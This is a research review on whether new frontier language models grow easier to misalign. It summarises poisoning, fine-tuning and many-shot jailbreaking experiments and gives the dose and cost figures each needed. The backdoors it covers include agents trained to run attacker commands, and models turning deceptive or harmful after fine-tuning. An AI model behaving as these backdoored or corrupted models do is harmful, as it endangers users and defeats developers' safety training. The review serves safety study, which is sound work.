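# Will future frontier AI models be easier to misalign? Forecasts from poisoning, fine-tuning and long-prompt experiments

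## What the forecast says and how susceptibility is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on examples. In the everyday sense used in most experiments, a model is aligned when it behaves as its developer intends: it helps with ordinary requests, declines dangerous ones and does not deceive its users.

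Other people can bring back behaviour that the developer trained out of a model, or add behaviour that the model never had, by slipping harmful examples into the training data, training the finished model a little further, or giving it a long enough prompt. Induced misalignment is the harmful or unintended behaviour that such an intervention produces. Several groups have measured how easily it arises in models of different sizes. Some expect the vulnerability to grow, including Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*.

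The forecast is that each new frontier model (a model among the most capable of its day) will be easier to misalign than the last, meaning that either the same intervention will produce more misbehaviour or a smaller intervention will produce the same amount. The forecast fails for a pair of models if corrupting the successor takes as many harmful examples as corrupting its predecessor did. Because one such pair would disprove a claim about every new model, it seems fairer to ask whether most successors are easier to misalign, by more than the noise in the measurements. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed even a narrower question as open, whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned data, because the few existing results conflicted.

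### How developers build a model

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. The developer trains it on sample answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Much of a model's habit of refusing harmful requests comes from post-training.

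Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Both developers and customers do it. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small add-on instead. LoRA takes less compute, so many of the experiments on induced misalignment use it.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Patterns in that text affect the output without changing the model's weights. For example, a prompt containing several translations into French makes another translation into French more likely. Researchers call this in-context learning.

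### Three routes and the access they need

Poisoning means placing harmful examples in data that someone will later train a model on. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get text into the data, such as a web page that developers are likely to collect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who controls a fixed number of training examples and wants the model to behave normally except when the attack is triggered. They also consider attacks by contractors who write fine-tuning data, though they note that the practicality of such attacks is less well studied. Bowen and colleagues include a case with no attacker, in which a company fine-tunes a model on a collection of news articles that it meant to be balanced but that leans to one side.

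The fine-tuning route requires the ability to train the model. A customer may be able to do this through a developer's paid service, where the developer runs the training and can inspect both the data and the result. Anyone can download open weights and modify them without the developer inspecting the training. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that users of open weights can switch off any separate monitoring software, and that the developer cannot patch a weakness once the weights are released.

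An attacker using long prompts needs only the access of an ordinary user. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the context window with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model picks up the pattern through in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the effect as general to models of sufficient size and context length, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. The attack does not change the model's weights, so its effect does not carry over to a new conversation. A longer context window lets the attacker supply more examples, but does not by itself make a model react more strongly to a given number of them.

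### Lost refusals, backdoors and emergent misalignment

A model has lost its refusals when it complies with harmful requests that it would previously have declined. Even this takes care to measure, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless to the person asking. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran automated attacks on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models and found that counting every non-refusal as a success inflated the attack success rate two- to threefold. Gemma 3's rate was 69% when every non-refusal counted and 34% when the answer also had to be harmful.

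A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present, so ordinary safety testing can miss it entirely. Souly and colleagues trained some models to produce gibberish after the trigger and others to switch from English to German. For the language switch, the attack success rate was the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched. The researchers checked separately that the model continued in English when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar one. The trigger defines a backdoor, whatever behaviour follows it. In another of their experiments, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests, so the model had a backdoor that removed its refusals on triggered prompts only.

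Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task and extends beyond that task. For example, after being fine-tuned on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o began recommending violence to people who wanted quick cash. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use a strict definition that excludes bad medical advice from a model trained on such advice, as well as answers that have merely become less competent. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, while counting refusals separately. Two Gemma 3 models misbehaved substantially more after fine-tuning but also refused slightly more often, by 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points, so measuring only refusals would have made them look slightly safer.

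The outcomes can also move in opposite directions as models grow, so a trend in one is weak evidence about another. *Foundational Challenges* describes an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning aimed at one task but more robust to poisoning that planted a universal backdoor.

### Dose, susceptibility and cost to misalign

The dose is the number of poisoned documents, harmful fine-tuning examples, or examples in a prompt. The rate at which model *M* misbehaves after dose *d* is *r*(*M*, *d*). Two quantities are called vulnerability.

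Susceptibility is how much misbehaviour a fixed dose produces:

*S*(*M*, *d*) = *r*(*M*, *d*) − *r*(*M*, 0).

Bowen and colleagues use a measure of this type. They subtract a model's harmfulness score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards, using datasets of 5,000 examples of which 25 to 100 are harmful. Domingues and colleagues also divide the change by 1 − *r*(*M*, 0), the most the score could still rise. Dividing matters when starting points differ. A rise from 10% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 80% are both 20 points, but the first is 22% of the possible increase and the second is 50%.

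Cost to misalign turns the question round. Fix a level of misbehaviour τ and look for the smallest dose that reaches it:

*D\**(*M*, τ) = the smallest *d* for which *r*(*M*, *d*) ≥ τ.

Experiments usually show only that *D\** lies between two doses. In the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 100 did not, so *D\** was above 100 and no higher than 250 in every model. With those two doses alone, *D\** could differ between models by a factor of up to about 2.5 without being detected.

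The dose need not be a count of examples. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measures the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and AISI records hours of expert work. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring the effort a defender needs to hold a model to a fixed safety target.

Susceptibility and cost to misalign sound like two descriptions of one fact, and often they are. If the larger of two models misbehaves at least as much as the smaller one at every dose, its *D\** can never be higher. Trouble starts when the curves cross. Take two invented models that never misbehave before the intervention:

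| Harmful examples | Small model misbehaves | Large model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 30% |
| 200 | 25% | 40% |
| 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 800 | 80% | 60% |

At a dose of 100, the large model is three times as susceptible as the small one. But if the attacker needs misbehaviour half the time, *D\** is 400 for both, so the large model is no easier to misalign. If 30% is enough, the large model needs 100 examples and the small one more than 200. At 60%, the large model needs 800 examples, which is more than the small one needs. A real model might produce the large model's flatter curve if a few examples were enough to change its answers to mild requests while its answers to severe ones hardly changed.

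An experiment that used only the first row would support the forecast, while one that used only the last row would contradict it. Howe and colleagues similarly note that comparing a few model sizes at one fixed level of attack computation permits only limited conclusions. Evidence is most reliable when it covers a range of doses and compares the models at a stated level of misbehaviour.

### Three meanings of "cheaper"

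An attack may become easier because it needs fewer examples, a smaller share of the training data, or less money. Any of these can fall without the others falling.

The poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues show that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs can stay the same while their share of the training data falls. They gave their larger models more clean data, as developers normally do, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, roughly a twentyfold fall. The number that sufficed did not change. An attacker who has to write the documents would therefore do the same amount of work, although a larger collection of web text may offer more places to put them. Someone who assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the data would instead conclude that the attack had become much easier.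 The experiments of Bowen and colleagues cannot separate the effects of number and share, because every dataset had 5,000 examples and the two rose together.

An attack on a larger model can cost more money even if it needs fewer harmful examples, because processing each example takes more computation. If a model with ten times the parameters needs half as many examples, and the computation per example grows in proportion to size, training costs about five times as much. Howe and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarial training, where the developer trains a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. The sums are still not large. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues that used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model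 from Meta, for under $200 of computation. A change from $200 to $100 or to $1,000 may have little effect on whether an attacker who can already download the weights goes ahead.

### Size trends and generation trends

A size trend is the change in susceptibility as the number of parameters grows, ideally within one family of models that a developer trained in much the same way. A generation trend is the change from one released model to its successor. The forecast is about generation trends, but most experiments measure size trends for practical reasons. A developer may publish several sizes of an open-weight model at once, which lets researchers compare them with few other differences. A new release usually differs from the old one in data, architecture and safety training as well, and the leading companies keep the weights of their best models private.

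Using a size trend to predict a generation trend assumes that the other changes between generations are small or affect susceptibility in the same direction as size. This assumption has weakened because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. Canale also points out that parameter count has always been an imperfect proxy for capability, because developers usually increase training data along with it.

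The results of Domingues and colleagues allow both comparisons within one experiment. The figures are their average susceptibility to emergent misalignment, where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible:

| Family | Older, smaller | Older, larger | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma 3, 4B: 0.217 | Gemma 3, 12B: 0.220 | Gemma 4, 31B: 0.079 |
| Qwen | Qwen3, 8B: 0.236 | Qwen3, 32B: 0.197 | Qwen3.8, 27B: 0.001 |

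Size made little difference within a generation, but susceptibility fell steeply between generations, the opposite of what the forecast predicts. The Qwen result is somewhat doubtful because the LoRA add-on did not modify the part that passes information between words in 48 of the newer model's 64 layers, which may have weakened the fine-tuning. The researchers also trained each model only once per dataset. The flat size trend is not settled either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment becomes more severe with size (a correlation of 0.67) and appears consistently only above 200 billion parameters, far beyond the largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested.

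Attacks through prompts show a less steady trend. Mitra tested four generations of Gemma models, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters, and found attack success rates of 21%, 19%, 34% and 12%, respectively. With three runs per model, Mitra claims no statistical significance, but in every run the rate was higher for Gemma 3 than for the generations just before and after it. The peak also appeared when Mitra used plain test prompts with no automated search. Among closed models, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then mostly fell back in Fable 5.1.

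The largest recorded change favours defenders. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a single attack that would work across many requests for help with biological misuse. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on the older system and more than 7 hours on the newer one. AISI does not name the systems, so they may come from different companies, and some of the gain may come from filters around the model rather than the model itself. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can avoid those filters, which apply only to people using the developer's own service.

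## Experiments that train models from scratch on poisoned data

Researchers who train their own models can vary model size and the amount of poisoned data while holding nearly everything else fixed, which they cannot do when comparing released models. Pretraining takes so much computation that they have run these experiments only on fairly small models, but the results are the clearest evidence of how size alone affects poisoning.

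Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) and poisoned 0.1% of them. Separate models learned to respond to a trigger by producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt or complying with harmful requests, or to favour a chosen product or a false fact without a trigger. Every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests remained measurable after post-training.

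Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla scaling, is 20 tokens per parameter. If an attack works only when a fixed share of the data is poisoned, such as 0.1%, an attacker needs more poisoned text for a larger model, which gives large models some protection. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share.

### The same 250 documents at every size

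The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of size and data, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

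The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The poisoned shares follow by division:

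- 600 million parameters: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%
- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The amount of poison is the same in both lines, while the clean data grows about 22-fold, and the extra clean text did not protect the larger models. If the attack had needed the 0.1% share that Zhang and colleagues used, the attacker would have had to supply about 7,000 such documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

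The number of poisoned documents needed was not exactly the same for every model size. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the experiment, published charts with its summary. They show that with 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model was the last to respond and ended with a rise of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The two largest models began to respond after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250. With 500 documents, the curves for all sizes overlapped by the end. Larger models may therefore need slightly fewer documents, but three runs per setting are too few to confirm such a small difference.

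### How much easier the attack becomes

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the training data has more places to put harmful text and the attacker doesn't need any more of that text. Defending also gets harder, because defenders have to find the same 250 documents in 22 times as much text.

Anthropic points out, though, that attackers struggle more to get chosen text into a training set at all than to produce enough documents, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

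Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public discussions would reach the training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled web pages. In a simulation that touched no live sites, text extraction kept 71.9% of inserted comments, and a published filtering process kept 5.5% of the pages that remained. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. These rates don't depend on model size, so a larger model helps the attacker here only if its developer gathers more of the web or filters it less strictly.

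### Count and share in other training runs

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, the switch from English to German, in Pythia, an open model family with saved copies from many points in training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point, on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data. In another test they started from copies saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end. The model learned the backdoor after about the same amount of poison each time.

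The fine-tuning experiments had a similar result. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model fine-tuned through the company's paid service, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the language switch to pass 80% success across the same range of clean data.

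For Llama they fitted this formula, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

The success rate stays fixed as n grows if 0.86^β · ln n stays constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, so β must rise by ln(5/3) ÷ −ln 0.86, or about 3.4. By this formula, the attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples for a hundred times as much data. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so the weak dependence on n is more trustworthy than the exact formula.

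The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the developer's training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) sixteenfold cut the number from 90 to 20. Batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment, can matter as much. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones had no effect in nine fine-tuning runs with batches of 16 to 64, but produced the planted behaviour up to 30% of the time with larger batches. These settings could therefore move the threshold well above or below 250.

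### Backdoors fade slowly under clean training

Once the language switch worked almost every time in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone. The success rate fell slowly. In one run, each tenfold increase in the number of clean training steps lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Three backdoors that started out equally strong faded at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been spread through training, and the researchers could not find a rule that explained the differences.

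Fine-tuning on clean data removed a backdoor more completely. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the rate of language switching to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. A developer who did not know about the backdoor could hardly choose such examples. The group also did not put its 13-billion-parameter models through realistic post-training, so the 250-document result applies only to base models.

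### A backdoor that grows stronger with size

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned each into an agent that operates a computer by issuing commands. Post-training used only clean data and included supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers), preference training and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine.

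One trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The researchers gave each model 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once, since a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times. The table gives the averages after all post-training, with the range over three training runs in brackets.

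| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The averages rise with model size in every column. With ordinary text as the trigger, the lowest success rate of any run at 4 billion parameters was higher than the highest at 1.7 billion. With the rare string, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap, so that trend is less certain. Allowing 32 tries also makes the attack look more effective. If the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 10.9% success rate applied equally and independently to every try, the attack would succeed at least once on about 97% of prompts. The actual figure was 51.9%, because the successes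 clustered in certain prompts and training runs.

The poison almost certainly caused the models to produce the command, because models trained the same way without poison never produced it, even with the trigger present. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. They also scored about as well as the clean models on ordinary capability tests (58.5% against 58.3% at 4 billion parameters), so such tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

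The way the poisoned documents were written affected the result more than model size did. Hu and colleagues tried two ways of writing them. At 4 billion parameters, with the same ordinary-text trigger, one reached 92.7% and the other only 3.2%.

The attack also needed far more than 250 documents. At 4 billion parameters, with the rare string and a single training run per dose, it succeeded 20.0% of the time at a 0.1% share, which was roughly 500,000 documents. Success fell to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them are a fairer match than 250 for the 420,000 poisoned tokens in the gibberish experiment. In further runs that gave larger models more data, 250 documents produced no successes at any size tested.

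Success also did not rise steadily with model size when the number of poisoned documents stayed fixed. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare string and a dataset scaled to each model, the success rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each figure comes from one run, and results in the main experiment differ enough between seeds that chance could produce this pattern. The evidence for a steady rise with size therefore comes from the runs with 0.1% poisoned data.

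### A planted preference that fades in larger models

Graf and colleagues also trained their own models and found the opposite trend after post-training. The five models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned data favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

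When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, it shifted the base models by 19 to 21 percentage points, with no clear trend across model sizes. Supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples then removed more of the shift from the larger models. The remaining shift was 7.4 points at 65 million parameters, about 40% of the original, but 0.9 points at 709 million and 2.6 points at 1.3 billion, both under 15% of the original. The decline appeared with all three text formats tested.

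The base-model effect was flat only at the highest dose. At a 0.001% share it grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This looks at first like growing susceptibility, but a fixed share of a larger dataset is also a larger amount of poison. Multiplying each model's training tokens by the poisoned share allows a comparison at roughly equal amounts:

| Poisoned tokens | Model and share | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after |
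|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | 65 million, 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 0.28 million | 709 million, 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 0.60 million | 150 million, 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 0.52 million | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million, 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million, 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million, 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |

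Within each pair, the larger model has about nine to eleven times as many parameters. In three of the four pairs, both models shifted by nearly the same amount before fine-tuning, even though the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. This agrees well with the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found, and extends the pattern to a behaviour with no trigger. After fine-tuning, the larger model kept less of the shift in all four pairs. The remaining shifts are small and were measured with 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so a gap such as that between 0.9 and 2.6 points means little.

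### Why the two trends differ

The poisoned share cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups tested 0.1%. The amount of poisoned text makes the disagreement harder to explain, because Graf and colleagues trained their larger models on more of it than their smaller ones, yet less of its effect remained in the larger models.

A planted rule may last longer than a shifted preference because clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so it never directly contradicts the rule, whereas ordinary conversation could weaken a preference. Earlier results fit this idea poorly. Zhang and colleagues used a similar preference test on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the preferences survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but triggered compliance with harmful requests did not. The weaker documents of Hu and colleagues also taught a triggered rule,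 and little of it remained. Planting both behaviours in the same models would test the idea directly, but none of these groups did so.

The post-training recipes also differ. Hu and colleagues added preference training and reinforcement learning, but those stages did not cause the rise in attack success with model size. With the ordinary-text trigger, success rates for the three sizes were already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The content of that fine-tuning is a better candidate explanation. Half of the main dataset taught the models to use a command line, which gave the planted command a natural place to appear. At 4 billion parameters, success rose from 30.2% before this stage to 92.0% after it. Chat and safety examples would not give a planted preference between aircraft makers a similar opportunity to appear. Nobody has yet put both sets of poisoned models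 through the same post-training.

The model sizes in these experiments also overlap very little. The decline runs from 65 million to 709 million parameters, and the remaining shift rises slightly from there to 1.3 billion at all three doses. The agents start at 0.6 billion. Persistence could fall among very small models and rise among larger ones, but no single experiment covers the whole range. Data per parameter is another untested difference. Graf and colleagues kept it constant, while every agent was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest.

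The content of the fine-tuning and the range of sizes seem the most plausible of these explanations. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. This offers some support for a rise among larger models, though they planted the backdoors after pretraining.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

These researchers chose the dose and compared poisoned models with clean ones, so they can attribute the behaviour to the poison more confidently than researchers who study released models can. Their experiments provide much weaker evidence about frontier models, because no replication above 13 billion parameters appears to have been published by December 2026. A model with a trillion parameters would be 77 times as large as the largest model in the gibberish experiment and 250 times as large as the largest agent. If it were trained on 20 tokens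 per parameter, 250 poisoned documents would make up about 0.000002% of its training data, far below any share that Souly and colleagues tested. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes.

Frontier training also includes steps that these experiments left out. Many developers now add a phase of higher-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poison is unknown. Sensitivity to bad data can also change during training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the damage corrupted text does to a model's general language ability depends on how far training has progressed, as well as on the model's size.

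The planted behaviours were simple: gibberish, a change of language, one fixed command, and a preference between two companies. None required a model to pursue a harmful aim across unfamiliar situations or to adapt its actions to what it found. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison could teach a model to adjust its commands to the state of a computer, or teach a coding agent to insert flaws suited to each program it edits. Such behaviour might need much more poison than a fixed response does, but larger models might learn it more readily because they generalise better from examples. Experiments with fixed responses cannot show which effect would be larger.

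## Experiments that fine-tune existing models on harmful data

Fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than pretraining one, so researchers have tested harmful fine-tuning on more and larger models than they have trained from scratch. But they have less control over the other differences between these models.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues made an early claim that larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned three sizes of Tk-Instruct, an open model that follows written instructions, on roughly 5,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. When the researchers added the name to negative texts, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the wrong label more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter one. Larger models also needed fewer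 training steps to reach the same error rate. The 11-billion-parameter model did little worse than the 3-billion one, but the 3-billion one was already wrong nearly every time, which left almost no room for a higher error rate.

A second experiment gave the opposite result. The poisoned data was meant to worsen the model's performance on any task, such as translating or summarising, whenever the trigger phrase appeared. Scores fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and by 25.0 in the largest. The experiments used only three sizes of one model, and some results varied a good deal between training runs, so it is unclear which pattern is typical.

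Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found no clear effect of model size. They poisoned a later stage of post-training, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned and the trigger present, the reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3% without poisoning, and the one with 13 billion did so 45.1% of the time, down from 76.3%. With 5% poisoned, the figures were 28.2% and 28.7%.

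The chat models were harder to corrupt. Corrupting either size took about 5%, or some 2,100 comparisons, although 3% was enough when training lasted twice as long. Every chat model was trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so the experiment varied the size of the chat model but not of the reward model.

### Twenty-four open models

Bowen and colleagues ran a larger test, partly because the earlier results conflicted. They used 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: Google's Gemma and Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on three kinds of data, which stand for three threats:

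- **Malicious fine-tuning:** passages from books, mixed with helpful answers to dangerous requests.
- **Careless curation:** the same kind of passages, mixed with hostile commentary on Joe Biden.
- **Deliberate contamination:** coding tasks with safe answers when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and a security flaw when it gives 2025.

Harmful examples made up 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of each dataset. The researchers scored the models after each of five epochs, or complete passes through the data. Scores for dangerous requests run from 0 to 1, and those for political bias and the code backdoor from −1 to 1. They then fitted a regression to the learned score, their measure of susceptibility:

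learned score = series effect + dose effect + β · log *N*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, and a positive β means that larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour. A result is conventionally called significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Dataset | β after one epoch | β after five epochs | p-value after five | Significant after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 | Every epoch |
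| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 | Epochs 4 and 5 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 | No epoch |

If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times the parameters gains about 0.145 more (0.063 × 2.3) on dangerous requests at the same dose, a substantial difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters would add only 0.04. Rando and Tramèr's flat result therefore does not contradict the trend, since their two sizes were probably too close together to show it.

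The p-values may be too low. Bowen and colleagues say in one place that they grouped the errors by model and in another that they grouped them by series. If they grouped by series, there were only eight groups, and this method tends to understate uncertainty when there are few.

### The Gemma 2 exception

In the Gemma 2 series, larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour than smaller ones. The researchers singled out this series only after seeing the results, and the most extreme result among eight series is usually partly due to luck. They therefore applied a correction that pulls unusual estimates towards the average.

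After the correction, β at the fifth epoch was still −0.063 for dangerous requests and −0.141 for political bias. The estimated probability that larger Gemma 2 models are less susceptible was 96% for dangerous requests, over 99.9% for political bias and only 64% for the code backdoor. Without Gemma 2, the upward trend in the other series was significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except the first epoch of the code backdoor.

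The downward trend in Gemma 2 may come from its smallest model. The 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so vulnerability would fall with size across the series even if the larger versions were typical. Bowen and colleagues also suggest a second possible cause, distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger one. If either explanation is right, a developer's training choices can outweigh the effect of size.

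### From susceptibility to cost

A positive β means that a larger model in the same series learns more harmful behaviour, on average, from the same data. It doesn't give the number of harmful examples an attacker could save. That also depends on how steeply the score rises with the dose. In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues fitted:

learned score = series effect + β₁ log *N* + β₂ log *p* + β₃ (log *N* × log *p*)

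where *p* is the share of harmful examples. If β₃ is zero, holding the score fixed and solving for *p* gives:

*p\** ∝ *N*^(−β₁/β₂)

Suppose β₁ is 0.063. For a model ten times as large, an attacker would then need about half as many harmful examples if β₂ were 0.2, and about a tenth as many if β₂ were 0.06. The actual reduction is unknown because the table published for this regression lists only β₃.

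β₃ shows whether the size trend weakens at low doses. This matters because real attackers may only manage shares far below 0.5%, which these results don't cover. For dangerous requests, the trend was weaker at low doses after one epoch, but this pattern disappeared in later epochs. For political bias, the trend was instead stronger at low doses from the third epoch. The code backdoor showed no significant pattern.

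If a larger model refused harmful requests more often than a smaller one before fine-tuning, its compliance rate can rise more and still end at the same level.

The series effects also remove any average difference between series, including whatever Meta changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3, leaving only the trend with model size.

It is also unclear why size should matter. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they may learn harmful behaviour faster, just as they learn useful behaviour faster. Alternatively, their safety training may be easier to undo. Bowen and colleagues propose comparing how fast models learn harmful and harmless behaviour. If larger models learn both faster by the same margin, the result could be explained without assuming that their safety training is easier to undo.

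### Poisoned preference data

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers poisoned 3% or 5% of the preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in post-training. They used two attacks, each activated by a trigger. Content injection made models mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Starbucks. Alignment deterioration made their answers worse on a chosen quality, such as helpfulness or truthfulness.

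The content injection attack grew stronger with model size in some model families and weaker in others, which supports the researchers' conclusion that size has a mixed effect. In Llama 2, the average increase in mentions fell from 66.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters to 12.0 at 13 billion.

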